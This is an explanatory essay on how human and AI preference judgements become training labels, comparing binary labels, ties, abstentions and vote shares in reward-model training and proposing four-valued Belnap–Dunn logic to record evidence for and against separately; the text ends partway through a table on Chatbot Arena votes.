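# Conflicting Evidence, No Evidence and Ties as Labels in AI Feedback

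## How judgements become binary labels

Companies train AI chatbots partly on human judgement. An annotator, a person who judges AI outputs for training or testing, reads a prompt with two responses, A and B, and picks the better one. Other annotators mark a single output as safe or unsafe, or a statement as true or false. Most datasets store each judgement as one of two values, even though the annotator may have thought the responses equally good, seen strong reasons on both sides, or had no way to tell. A group of annotators can also split evenly. The model is trained only on the stored label, so the format of the label limits what the model can learn.

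### From a judgement to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe in three stages in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, developers fine-tune a language model that has learned to predict text on answers written by people. Next, annotators say which of two or more model responses to a prompt they prefer, and the developers use these comparisons to train a reward model. This is usually a language model whose last layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single number, the score of a response to a prompt. Finally, an algorithm adjusts the original model (the "policy") towards responses with higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

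Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a collection of people's feedback on many chatbots. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One response names Jacob Zuma. The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, as of the model's last update, and advises checking a newer source. The user preferred the second. Such comparisons are popular because people find them easy to make. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that an annotator who could not say whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 may still be confident about which of two answers is more accurate.

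To get from comparisons to scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired contests. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of the two responses. Then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 for A gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model so that the recorded judgements become probable, which it does by lowering a quantity called the cross-entropy loss. For one judgement with target μ,

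loss = −μ log P(A beats B) − (1 − μ) log P(B beats A)

where μ is 1 if the annotator chose A and 0 if the annotator chose B. When A leads by 1, the loss is 0.31 for an annotator who chose A and 1.31 for one who chose B. Only the difference between the scores enters either formula.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. In place of the reward model's scores, it uses the policy's probabilities for the two responses relative to the starting model's. An AI judge is a language model that compares or rates outputs in place of an annotator.

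According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a preference dataset usually consists of triples of a prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response. A triple can't record a tie, so whoever builds the dataset must either label one of the tied responses as preferred or leave the comparison out.

### The wider choice of answers in 2017

The loss above does not require binary labels, since μ can take any value from 0 to 1. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made use of this when they brought the method to deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on comparisons between video clips one to two seconds long. Contractors pressed the left or right arrow key to choose a clip, the up key for "tie" and the down key for "can't tell". The instructions reserved "tie" for clips that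 looked about the same, and "can't tell" for clips that contractors did not understand or found hard to evaluate.

One of the robot tasks was to balance a pendulum, and the instructions warned contractors to expect many ties and many "can't tells". Ties would occur when the pendulum had fallen over, and "can't tells" when it had swung off the side of the screen. Contractors who saw two fallen pendulums knew that the clips were equally bad, but an empty screen gave them no information about either clip.

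Christiano and colleagues stored ties and "can't tell" answers differently. They recorded a tie as μ = ½, with half the weight on each clip. The loss for such a record is lowest when the two scores are equal, so every tie pulls the scores together. They kept no record of "can't tell" answers. This is reasonable for training the reward model, since an annotator who cannot tell has given no reason to move either score. But it also makes a comparison that no annotator could judge indistinguishable from one that no annotator saw. The Atari instructions also asked contractors to keep "can't tell" to a minimum unless they were truly confused, so even a full log of the key presses would probably undercount the hard cases.

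### One comparison in four versions

To illustrate the losses, suppose a user asks what to do about a knee that hurts after running. Response A recommends a week of rest, and response B recommends gentle exercise. Ten annotators compare the two responses and can give any of the 2017 answers. The case has four versions. In the *unanimous* version, all ten choose A. In the *split* version, five choose A and five choose B. In the *equal* version, all ten say the responses are equally good. In the *can't-tell* version, all ten say they cannot tell, perhaps because they know nothing about knee pain.

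A developer who wants one label for the comparison might take the majority vote, store the share of votes for A, or delete every comparison without a clear winner.

| Version | Majority vote | Share of votes for A | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous: 10 choose A | A | 1 | A |
| Split: 5 choose A, 5 choose B | No majority; a coin toss stores A or B | 0.5 | Nothing |
| Equal: 10 report a tie | No majority; a coin toss stores A or B | 0.5, with each tie as half a vote | Nothing |
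| Can't tell: 10 abstain | No majority; a coin toss stores A or B | 0.5 with half votes; no value if abstentions do not count | Nothing |

Majority vote with a coin toss does the most damage. Whenever the coin lands on A, all four versions get the same label, and the reward model trains on a random result as if ten people had agreed on it. Deleting the undecided versions avoids the false label, but makes the three impossible to tell apart from one another or from any comparison that nobody judged.

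Using the share of votes as the label distinguishes the unanimous case from the other two, but it gives an even split and ten ties the same label. Keeping all ten judgements as separate records does not help either. If P is the probability that A beats B, five records with μ = 1 and five with μ = 0 give a total loss of −5 log P − 5 log(1 − P), and so do ten ties with μ = ½. A reward model trained on these records therefore learns the same preference whether the annotators split evenly or all judged the responses equal.

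Real datasets mix these methods. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) describes an open NVIDIA dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons. Three to five annotators judged each comparison on a six-point scale, from −3 (response 1 much better) to 3 (response 2 much better). The scale had no zero, so annotators could not report a tie. The team kept the three annotations that agreed most, dropped the comparison if those three were more than two points apart, and rounded their average to a whole number. When mild votes in opposite directions cancelled out, the comparison appeared as "A = B" in the published data, and the team left it out of reward-model training.

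So a disagreement can be recorded in this dataset as a tie, or it can be filtered out. Suppose three of five annotators put A two points ahead and the other two put B two points ahead. The dataset keeps the three annotations that agree most, which are the three for A, so the record looks the same as if all five had put A two points ahead. Wang and colleagues filter this way because they take large disagreement as a sign that a task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something. Reward models trained on the filtered data beat earlier ones by about ten percentage points on two benchmarks, although that comparison does not isolate the effect of the filter.

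### What the shortcuts assume

Deleting undecided votes and counting each as half a vote both rely on a guess about what undecided people would have said if they had to choose. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, tested both guesses with 15 hypothetical questions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. One group of 60 people had to choose a patient. Another group of 62 could also answer that they would flip a coin, and they gave that answer in 275 of 930 responses.

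In the group without the coin, the more popular patient received 83% of the votes. In the group with the coin, that patient's share was 89% if coin flips were dropped and 77% if each flip counted as half a vote for either side. McElfresh and colleagues used statistical tests to reject both ways of handling the flips. If the two groups were alike, the people who asked for a coin would have picked the popular patient roughly seven times in ten under a forced choice, where they had to pick one of the options offered. This is a point in favour of binary labels, because a forced choice records leanings that undecided people can withhold when they have an undecided button.

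The treatment of ties also changes the results when people compare whole models. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote on answers from two anonymous chatbots, ties are most common between models of similar quality. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 21.1% among nearly level pairs, and the smallest measured margins shrink further once ties count. For example, if one model gets 40 votes, the other gets 30 and there are 30 ties, the leader's share is 57% if the analyst drops the ties, 55% if each tie counts as half a vote for each model, and 40% if ties count against the leader.

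### Tie, conflict and no evidence

The three undecided versions of the knee comparison differ in what the annotators found out. A tie is a positive finding, because they examined both responses and judged them equally good. Conflict means that there is evidence both for and against the claim that A is better than B. No evidence means that nobody has reported anything for or against that claim, as when ten annotators abstain. Each version calls for a different next step. An orthopaedic surgeon might quickly settle the can't-tell version. More annotators would add little to the equal version. In the split version, it would help to find out who is in each group, or whether the prompt left out something both groups needed to know, such as how long the knee has hurt.

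An annotator may abstain because of conflicting reasons as well as ignorance. The 2017 instructions assigned the same key to clips that a contractor did not understand and clips that were hard to evaluate, and a comparison can be hard to evaluate because the annotator sees reasons to prefer each option. One response about the knee might be medically sounder and the other far clearer, so a single annotator who cares about both qualities can be conflicted.

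Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model this inner conflict mathematically. A person has several priorities, and each option has a tally of the evidence in its favour, weighted by the importance of the priorities behind it. If both tallies are low, the person is indifferent, as when deciding whether a trolley should hit an old sandwich or a plastic bag. If both are high and close together, the person is in conflict, as when deciding whether to save their mother or a thousand strangers from the trolley. A Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the tallies, so it predicts an even chance whether both are 0.02 or both are 0.45.

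Flanigan and Si also prove when forcing a choice loses nothing. Bradley–Terry and its relatives are the special case of their model in which the judgement on one input does not depend on what happens on others, and any difference between the tallies is enough for a decision. In that case, indecision is only noise between two definite answers. This is the most exact statement of the case for binary labels, which then depends on whether people judge this way. Their evidence on this is only suggestive. In transcripts of interviews about kidney allocation, 18 of 20 participants showed some sign of indecision, but the signs included ordinary hedging and self-correction, and only 8 participants showed them on two or more of their three comparisons. Choosing who gets a kidney is also much harder than choosing between two chatbot answers.

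Conflict within annotators can look exactly like disagreement among them. If ten torn people must each pick a response, about five will pick A and five B, as if they were two camps with settled views. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that no number of anonymous forced choices can resolve this ambiguity. An even split is equally consistent with people who would each answer differently on another day, two lasting camps, people who had no verdict and were forced to guess, or any mixture of the three. If two of these situations produce the same votes, any test based only on those votes will be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

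Two changes to the procedure recover the missing information. First, the developer can give the same annotator the same comparison twice. Annotators with a lasting preference repeat their answer, while those who are guessing contradict themselves about half the time. Lasting disagreement therefore makes two annotators differ more often than one annotator differs from their own earlier answer. Second, the developer can add a button for annotators who have no verdict and count its uses. If ties and abstentions share a button, the developer learns only their total. The repeat method requires the second answer to be independent of the first, but an annotator who remembers the first answer may just repeat it. The proof also assumes that people without a verdict guess evenly. If they favour, say, whichever response comes first, and nobody knows how strongly, the developer cannot recover even the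 average preference between A and B.

### Better and acceptable

Judging A better than B doesn't establish whether either is acceptable. The annotators in the unanimous version may have thought that both pieces of advice were sound and A slightly sounder, or that both were dangerous and A less so. A tie doesn't establish acceptability either, since both options may have failed, as the two fallen pendulums of 2017 had.

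Zhao shows that adding the same number to a reward model's scores for all responses to a prompt leaves every Bradley–Terry probability unchanged. Scores of 9 and 8 fit a comparison exactly as well as scores of −8 and −9. The zero point is arbitrary for each prompt, so a developer cannot conclude from a high score that a response is good enough to show to a user.

Some formats let annotators judge acceptability. The NVIDIA annotators could answer "Neither response is valid", but a single such answer removed the comparison from the dataset, so the judgement never became a training label. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), a relative of DPO, trains on single responses that people have marked desirable or undesirable. These labels concern acceptability but don't record which of two desirable answers is better. They are also binary, so they can't distinguish disagreement from lack of knowledge.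 Ten annotators may split evenly on whether the advice to rest is acceptable, or none of them may know. Each of the three claims about the knee can have evidence for it, evidence against it, both or neither, and four-valued logic treats these possibilities as separate values.

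## Four-valued logic: separate records of evidence for and against

Nuel Belnap and Michael Dunn developed four-valued logic in the 1970s. Belnap was thinking of a computer that answers questions using what several people have told it. *A capacity-based framework encompassing Belnap–Dunn logic for reasoning about multisource information* (Ciucci and Dubois, 2019) describes his set-up. For each simple claim, such as "this runner has torn a ligament", an informant can assert the claim, deny it or keep silent. The computer stores the reports without judging who is right, and never deletes any. With enough informants, one will eventually assert what another has denied. In classical logic a contradiction implies every other claim, so a single disagreement about a ligament would let the computer derive unrelated false claims, such as that Jacob Zuma is still president of South Africa.

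### Two bits for each claim

Belnap's remedy was to record assertions and denials separately, using two bits for each claim. The "told true" bit is 1 if at least one informant has asserted the claim, and the "told false" bit is 1 if at least one has denied it. The four combinations are the four values of the logic.

| Value | Told true | Told false | Value of the negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| True only | 1 | 0 | False only |
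| False only | 0 | 1 | True only |
| Both | 1 | 1 | Both |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | Neither |

Negation swaps the bits, because whoever asserts a claim denies its negation. Swapping two equal bits changes nothing, so "both" and "neither" are their own negations.

To merge two reports, the computer sets each bit to 1 if it is 1 in either report. If one annotator asserts a claim, giving (1, 0), and another denies it, giving (0, 1), the merged record is (1, 1), or "both". A third annotator who abstains contributes (0, 0) and leaves the record unchanged. Neither the order of the reports nor repeating them affects the result. This makes the record simple to maintain, but also crude. One mistaken denial permanently turns "true only" into "both", and nine assertions and one denial leave the same record as five of each, a difference that only a count of votes would show.

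The bits of a combined claim follow from the bits of its parts. "p and q" is told true if both p and q are told true, and told false if at least one of them is told false. "p or q" is told true if at least one of them is told true, and told false only if both are told false. Working through all the cases gives two tables.

| p and q | q true | q both | q neither | q false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p true | True | Both | Neither | False |
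| p both | Both | Both | False | False |
| p neither | Neither | False | Neither | False |
| p false | False | False | False | False |

| p or q | q true | q both | q neither | q false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p true | True | True | True | True |
| p both | True | Both | True | Both |
| p neither | True | True | Neither | Neither |
| p false | True | Both | Neither | False |

*Revisiting the Dunn-Belnap logic* (Blasio, 2022) defines the two rankings of the values that underlie these rules. In the truth order, a value moves up when it gains the told-true bit or loses the told-false bit. "False only" is at the bottom, "true only" is at the top, and "both" and "neither" are in between, unranked relative to each other. "And" gives the highest value that is equal to or below each of its parts, and "or" gives the lowest value that is equal to or above each of them.

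In the information order, a value moves up whenever it gains a bit. "Neither" is at the bottom, "both" is at the top, and the two definite values lie between. Merging reports never moves a claim down this order. The order puts ignorance and conflict at opposite ends, whereas a single scale from false to true has to put them at the same midpoint, as a stored share of 0.5 does.

### Why a contradiction does not spread

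In classical logic, any claim can be derived from a contradiction in a few steps. Let p be "running caused the pain" and q be "the runner needs surgery". One annotator asserted p and another denied it.

1. p is true, on the word of the first annotator.
2. So "p or q" is true, since one true part is enough.
3. p is false, on the word of the second annotator.
4. So q is true, since "p or q" holds and p has dropped out.

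In Belnap–Dunn logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion is told true whenever all its premises are. Suppose p has the value "both" and q has the value "false only". Then p is told true, and so are its negation and "p or q", which has the value "both" in the table. But q is not told true, so step 4 fails. The only support for "p or q" came from p, and the second annotator's denial of p did not cancel that support, so the case for the runner's surgery is no stronger than before.

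The drawback is that step 4 is invalid in general, even where nobody disagrees about p. This form of argument is common and useful. For example, if the fault is in the knee or the hip, and it isn't in the hip, then it is in the knee. Ciucci and Dubois show that adding one rule that allows such steps turns the system into Kleene's three-valued logic, which has no value for conflict. A computer can therefore reason in the ordinary way about claims without conflict, as long as it checks for conflict first.

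Belnap–Dunn logic also has no tautologies, which are formulas that hold no matter what has been reported. For example, "p or not p" gets the value "neither" when nobody has reported on p. If every claim has at least one report, "neither" is never used, and the other three values give Priest's Logic of Paradox, in which "p or not p" is always told true.

### From claims to preferences

Two bits on the claim "A is better than B" handle three of the four versions of the knee comparison. If all ten annotators choose A, the value is "true only". An even split gives "both", and ten abstentions give "neither". But the two bits can't distinguish ten ties from ten preferences for B. Annotators who find the responses equally good deny that A is better, so the value is "false only" in either case.

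Tsoukiàs and Vincke, in *A new axiomatic foundation of the partial comparability theory*, avoid this by starting from the weaker claim that one option is at least as good as the other. They assess the claim in both directions and give each direction one of the four values. An annotator who chooses A asserts that A is at least as good as B and denies that B is at least as good as A. An annotator who reports a tie asserts both claims, and one who cannot tell neither asserts nor denies either claim.

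With ordinary true-or-false values, the two claims give three relations: strict preference if only one claim holds, indifference if both hold, and incomparability if neither holds. Four values for each claim give 16 combinations, but six are mirror images of others with A and B exchanged, which leaves ten relations. The knee versions appear in italics in the table.

| | B at least as good as A: true | Both | Neither | False |
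|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at least as good as B: true | Indifference (*equal*) | Semi-indifference | Semi-preference for A | Strict preference for A (*unanimous*) |
| Both | Semi-indifference | Weak indifference (*split*) | Semi-weak preference for A | Weak preference for A |
| Neither | Semi-preference for B | Semi-weak preference for B | Weak incomparability (*can't tell*) | Semi-incomparability |
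| False | Strict preference for B | Weak preference for B | Semi-incomparability | Incomparability |

The records now distinguish all four versions, which no single stored label did. A tie has support in both directions and no opposition. Conflict has support and opposition in both directions, and an absence of evidence has neither. The names are less helpful than the bits, since "weak indifference" sounds like a mild tie but here describes two groups of five who flatly disagree.

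The bottom right corner has no counterpart among the 2017 answers. Annotators would have to deny both claims to reach it, perhaps because one response is medically sounder, the other is clearer, and they see no way to weigh soundness against clarity. Their denials would be evidence about the two responses, whereas the lack of answers from ten people who know nothing about knees is not.

Setting a bit can require more than one report. Tsoukiàs and Vincke give an example in which five examiners assess five candidates, named a to e, and may call two candidates level or incomparable. There is evidence for "x is at least as good as y" if at least three examiners place x level with y or above it. There is evidence against the claim if at least two place y strictly above x. In a true-or-false version of the rule, a claim holds if it meets the first threshold but not the second. Under that version,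 a and e are level, c beats d, and the other eight pairs are incomparable.

Four values separate those eight pairs. For b and c, there is too little evidence for or against either claim. For b and e, two examiners favoured b, two favoured e and the fifth found them incomparable. Each claim therefore has opposition but too little support, so both get the value "false". The examiners also split two against two on a and d, but the fifth called them level. That answer brings the support for each claim to three, so each gets the value "both".

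The resulting relation depends heavily on the thresholds. If any single report can set a bit, the *split* version of the knee comparison counts as weak indifference. If support instead requires six annotators out of ten and opposition requires four, the same proportions as with the examiners, the responses are incomparable. Each claim has five supporters and five opponents, so both claims are false. The votes are the same in both cases, so if a developer stores only the relation, that record reflects the choice of thresholds as well as the evidence.

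### Reasons against one option are not reasons for the other

Fortemps and Słowiński argue in *A Graded Quadrivalent Logic for Ordinal Preference Modelling* that a reason to think A is not as good as B is not always a reason to prefer B. This distinction is a reason to use four bits for one comparison, which may otherwise seem excessive. Their example is the choice of a government minister. A candidate's missing skills count in favour of rivals who have those skills. But a candidate may also have enemies who will be unhappy with the appointment without being friends of any rival. If the candidate is not chosen, their hostility has no further consequence.

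They conclude that a comparison involves four separate questions: whether there are arguments for and against the claim that a is at least as good as b, and whether there are arguments for and against the reverse claim. They also distinguish relative arguments, which concern the two options together, from absolute ones, which compare each option with a neutral point. A dangerous dose in response A is an absolute argument against A, even if response B contains one too, but a forced choice between A and B cannot record it.

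The case for separate records is strongest when an option can have faults that don't affect how the other options are judged. If annotators are asked only which of two summaries is shorter, every reason against one is a reason for the other, so two of the four questions are redundant.

### "Both" and "neither" make "false"

One entry in the table for "and" looks like a mistake. Suppose annotators disagree about whether a response is accurate, and nobody has checked whether it is safe. The first claim has the value "both" and the second "neither". The table gives "false only" for "the response is accurate and safe", even though its accuracy is merely in dispute and nobody has objected to its safety.

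The combined claim is told true only if both parts are told true, and nobody has asserted that the response is safe. It is told false if at least one part is told false, and somebody has denied that the response is accurate. The bits are therefore (0, 1).

This result is unjustified if "false only" means that the response has failed, but correct if it means that there are reports against the combined claim and none for it. The annotator who denied that the response is accurate also denied, by implication, that it is accurate and safe, and no one has vouched for both. If someone later confirms that the response is safe, the combined claim moves from "false only" to "both", because each part has now been asserted, so a developer who had deleted the response at "false only" would have acted on a provisional record.

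Other entries in the table are harder to defend. Ciucci and Dubois propose a different procedure, which first works out what each source is committed to by ordinary logic and only then asks whether any source accepts or rejects the combined claim. For "both" and "neither" this agrees with the table. But they give an example with three sources and three claims, a, b and c, in which it does not:

- One source denies b, and adds that at least one of a and c is true without saying which.
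- Another denies a, and adds that b and c are either both true or both false.
- The last asserts a and b.

Claims a and b each have one assertion and one denial, so the tables give "both" for "a and not b". But none of the three sources accepts that combination, and two reject it. The supposed evidence for it joins one source's assertion of a to another source's denial of b.

Annotation can easily produce the same error. Suppose one annotator finds a response accurate but unsafe, and another finds it safe but inaccurate. They agree that the response is not "accurate and safe". But if the developer merges their answers on each question first, accuracy and safety each get the value "both", and so does "accurate and safe", as if the annotators disagreed about it. The developer can avoid this by combining each annotator's own answers before merging across annotators.

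That order of work has a drawback when annotators divide the job. If a doctor checks only accuracy, a lawyer checks only safety, and both approve, no single person has endorsed the combination, so Ciucci and Dubois's procedure gives "neither" for "accurate and safe". The table gives "true only", which is surely what the developer wants.

The example also contains a report that Belnap's computer could not store. The computer accepts reports only on simple claims, so it cannot store a report from a source who knows that a or c is true but not which. An annotator may well be in this position when two responses give different dates for the same event and the annotator is sure that at least one date is wrong but doesn't know which.

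### Truth values or states of information

Dubois had earlier made a more basic objection in *On Ignorance and Contradiction Considered as Truth-Values* (2008). He argued that Belnap's approach confuses truth values with states of information. The runner either has torn a ligament or hasn't, whatever anyone has told the computer. "Neither" and "both" describe the reports, so it is a mistake to calculate with them as if they were truth values of the claim itself.

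The mistake matters because a truth table determines the value of a combined claim from the values of its parts alone, which is often wrong for information. If nobody has reported on the ligament, then "the ligament is torn" and "the ligament is not torn" both have the value "neither", and so does the claim that one or the other is true, even though everyone knows that it is. But if the two claims are unrelated, such as "the ligament is torn" and "the runner is left-handed", and nobody has reported on either, then "neither" is the right value for the claim that at least one is true. The parts have the same values in both cases but the combined claims should have different ones, so no truth table can get both right.

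Wansing and Belnap replied in *Generalized truth values* (2010). A generalized truth value is a set of ordinary truth values, and each of Belnap's four values is one of the sets formed from "true" and "false". The set containing both means the computer has been told that a claim is true and also that it is false. It does not imply that the ligament is both torn and intact. On this reading, the logic concerns what a computer should report based on what it has been told, so the values were states of information from the start.

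This answers the charge that the logic attributes contradictions to the world. The tables still have a problem with the two annotators who both reject a response, even when everyone understands the values as summaries of reports. In designing labels, the names of the values matter much less than whether the developer calculates with them. Blasio's version, which starts from people who accept or reject a claim, fits annotation better than a version based on truth. She treats accepting and rejecting as independent attitudes, so one person can do both or neither. She also objects that the standard definition of a valid argument depends only on what people accept, although rejections carry just as much information.

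Four values can lose information when annotators can report conflict themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Truth Values and Multilattices* notes that Belnap's four values suit a single computer whose sources deal only in true and false. Suppose one source reports "true only" and another reports "both". Merging the bits gives "both", which hides that one source reported no conflict. To keep that information, the computer has to store the set of values it has received. Four values can form 16 such sets, so the computer needs 16 values. Another computer that collects reports from computers like this one would need 65,536.

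### What a label store needs

Most preference data needs only Belnap's two bits for each claim, which record support and opposition separately, and his rule for merging reports. It does not need the connectives. A reward model does not draw conclusions from its training labels by logical steps, so an argument like the one about surgery poses no risk to it. Five votes for A and five for B pull the predicted probability towards one half.

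The connectives matter when a developer derives one label from several, such as an "acceptable" label from separate judgements of accuracy, safety and tone. The safest design stores each annotator's pair of bits for each claim. The developer can then use the truth tables where different annotators judged different claims, combine each annotator's answers separately where everyone judged every claim, and apply different thresholds later. Keeping the pairs separate also makes 16 values unnecessary, because a conflict within one annotator's answers remains distinct from a disagreement between two annotators.

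The word "not" is ambiguous in a search of such records, so *4DL* (Costa, 2022) uses two negations. One means that there is evidence that the claim is false, and the other means only that there is no evidence that it is true. A developer who searches for responses that are "not safe" could want those that an annotator has called unsafe or those that no annotator has called safe. The two searches return the same list if each response has a single safe-or-unsafe bit. If separate bits record the evidence for and against safety, a response that nobody has checked appears only on the second list, and a disputed response appears only on the first.

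Even two bits may be too few for some purposes. Basu (2026), in *How a computer might think*, adds a fifth value to separate what is not yet known from what cannot be known. "Neither" covers both cases, but a developer deciding whether to pay for more annotators would want to know which one applies.

### From bits to degrees

Graded versions of the logic replace the two bits with two numbers from 0 to 1, the first for the strength of the evidence for a claim and the second for the strength of the evidence against it. This lets them distinguish a weak objection from a strong one. Belnap's four values are the corners of the resulting square: (1, 0) is "true only", (0, 1) is "false only", (1, 1) is "both" and (0, 0) is "neither".

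Fortemps and Słowiński assume only that people can rank arguments by strength. Each number is the strength of the best argument on its side, so repeating an argument adds nothing. From the two numbers they calculate how far a claim is in each of the four states:

true only = min(for, 1 − against)

both = min(for, against)

neither = min(1 − for, 1 − against)

false only = min(1 − for, against)

If the evidence for a claim has strength 0.8 and the evidence against it has strength 0.6, the claim is "true only" to degree 0.4, "both" to degree 0.6, and "false only" and "neither" to degree 0.2 each. Conflicting evidence ("both") is the best description, though the other labels also apply to some degree. The degrees add up to 1.4, so they are not shares of a whole, and averaging them over many comparisons would be hard to justify.

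*Two-layered logics for paraconsistent probabilities* (Bílková, Frittella and colleagues, 2023) studies two ways of assigning probabilities to claims when the information may be contradictory or incomplete. The first gives each claim a probability of being true and an independent probability of being false, which need not add up to 1. The second divides a total of 1 among belief, disbelief, conflict and uncertainty, which correspond to "true only", "false only", "both" and "neither".

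The two forms are related by simple sums:

for = belief + conflict

against = disbelief + conflict

for + against = 1 + conflict − uncertainty

In an example from Bílková and colleagues, situations with a total weight of 2/3 contain information both for and against a claim, and the rest, with weight 1/3, contain only information against it. The claim then has conflict 2/3, disbelief 1/3, and no belief or uncertainty. The evidence for it is 2/3 and the evidence against it is 1, for a total of 5/3.

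The last equation shows that the four parts can't be recovered from a single claim's two totals alone. If five of ten annotators see only evidence for a claim and the other five see only evidence against it, both totals are 0.5, and conflict and uncertainty are both 0. If five annotators instead see evidence on both sides and the other five see none, both totals are still 0.5, but conflict and uncertainty are each 0.5. Bílková and colleagues can convert between the two forms because their models also give a probability to the combined claim "p and not p", which is the missing amount of conflict. In annotation, the equivalent is a record of how often the same person reported evidence both for and against the claim.

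These probabilities also avoid part of Dubois's objection. In the version that Bílková and colleagues adopt, the probabilities of p and q alone do not determine the probability of "p and q", so it isn't calculated from a table. They chose this version over an earlier one by Dunn, in which those two probabilities do determine it, because belief does not seem to work that way.

A graded record is useful only if its scores for and against a claim come from different questions. *Decoupling Evidence Sources in Paraconsistent Logic* by Nakamura, Drummond and colleagues (2026) examines applications that measure the evidence for a claim and then set the evidence against it to 1 minus that score. These applications measure contradiction as for + against − 1, which is positive when there is too much evidence to be consistent and negative when there is too little. Nakamura and colleagues prove that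 the sign then depends on how the developer combines the sources, not on the data.

Suppose two annotators are 0.9 and 0.2 confident that A is at least as good as B, so the evidence against is 0.1 and 0.8. If the developer keeps the lower figure on each side, the record is (0.2, 0.1) and the contradiction score is −0.7, which suggests a lack of evidence. Keeping the higher figures gives (0.9, 0.8) and a score of +0.7, which suggests strong conflict. Averaging gives (0.55, 0.45) and a score of zero, as it would for any other pair of annotators. The size of the first two scores, 0.7, is the gap between the annotators' confidence levels, and Nakamura and colleagues stress that disagreement between sources differs from conflict in the evidence.

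A reward model's scores have a similar limitation. Tsoukiàs and Vincke show how to get four-valued claims from a numerical score with two thresholds. With thresholds of 1 and 3, the claim that B is at least as good as A is "true only" if A leads by no more than 1, "both" if A leads by more than 1 and up to 3, and "false only" if A leads by more than 3. No lead produces "neither", because there is always a score difference, even between two responses about which the model learned nothing.

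Nakamura and colleagues solve this by collecting the two numbers from separate sources. In their example of a university course, exam results are the evidence that a student has met the course's aims, and poor engagement is the evidence against. They tested the classification only on simulated students. An annotator comparing two responses, A and B, would answer one question about the reasons to accept that A is at least as good as B, and another about the reasons to reject it.

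## What annotators do when offered more than two answers

Few annotation projects collect the reasons for and against a claim separately. Most take one answer per comparison, and they differ in what an annotator can choose when two responses are equally good, both are bad, or the annotator can't judge them.

### Answers that share a button

In the simplest format, a forced choice, the annotator can only pick A or B. Many developers also ask how much better the chosen response is. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta collected more than a million comparisons this way to train its chat models. Annotators graded their choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/ unsure". A doctor who sees almost no difference in quality between the responses might give the knee comparison the lowest grade, but so might someone who knows nothing about knees and has picked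 one at random.

Meta stored both answers as a preference for the chosen response. The grade only determined how much higher the reward model should learn to score that response. On new comparisons, the helpfulness reward model predicted annotators' choices 80.7% of the time when they had called one response significantly better, but only 54.7% of the time for the lowest grade (chance is 50%). These figures don't show how much of the drop came from nearly identical responses and how much from annotators who were guessing.

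For Llama 3, Meta called the lowest grade "marginally better" and trained only on the top two grades, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose and train their models' values, quotes Anthropic's account of a similar policy in 2022, which left out ties and the weakest preferences and weighted the remaining comparisons equally. Such policies keep many guesses out of the reward model's training data, but they also discard judgments that two responses were equally good.

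Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, gave NVIDIA's annotators no tie button because they wanted to reduce "sitting-on-the-fence behavior" and make annotators look harder at small differences. Their data give this reasoning some support. Annotators had also rated each response separately for helpfulness on a five-point scale, and when two responses had the same rating, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. A tie button might have hidden many of those preferences. But in 22% of tasks, opposing votes still cancelled out, and the team excluded those tasks from training. Annotators who might have reported a tie probably cast some of those opposing votes.

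A format with a tie option can still merge other answers. Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, tested whether misleading hints make language models abandon correct answers. To check their automatic scoring, they had annotators compare 1,500 pairs of responses using four labels: "A", "B", "Tie" and "Both bad / cannot judge". The last label covered both pairs of wrong responses and items that annotators could not judge reliably, so it doesn't show whether the annotators reached a judgment.

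Annotators used that label for 8.3% of the pairs and "Tie" for 36.5%. They could see the correct answer, so both models probably got the question wrong in most of the 8.3%. Sun and colleagues counted both labels as half a win for each response. This did little harm because they only wanted to know whether people and the automatic scorer ranked the models alike. But anyone who reused the labels to find badly written questions could not tell those questions from ones that both models got wrong.

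| Project | Both equally good | Both bad | Cannot judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot and Atari clips, 2017 | "Tie" | "Tie" | "Can't tell" |
| *Llama 2* | "Negligibly better/ unsure" | Forced choice, with an extra safety label in the safety data | "Negligibly better/ unsure" |
| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | Forced choice | "Neither response is valid" | Skip the task |
| Chatbot Arena | "Tie" | "Both are bad" | No button |
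| Sun and colleagues | "Tie" | "Both bad / cannot judge" | "Both bad / cannot judge" |

### Rising standards on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena has separate buttons for "tie" and "both are bad", so its records can be used to check whether people use them differently. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that did not change during that time. The models were either dated versions that vendors publish as fixed or models whose weights anyone can download.

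In their account, a voter sees qualities qA and qB in the two responses and has a minimum standard, r. The voter presses "both are bad" if even the better response falls short, that is, if max(qA, qB) < r. To find out whether this became more common, they fitted the equation

P(both bad) = level for the pair + β × months since May 2023

Each of the 2,231 model pairs has its own level, so β depends only on how verdicts on the same two models changed. They repeated the analysis for the other votes.

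| Vote | Average share | Change per month, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| One response wins | 63.9% | −1.62 |
| Tie | 19.0% | −0.09 |
| Both are bad | 17.1% | +1.71 |

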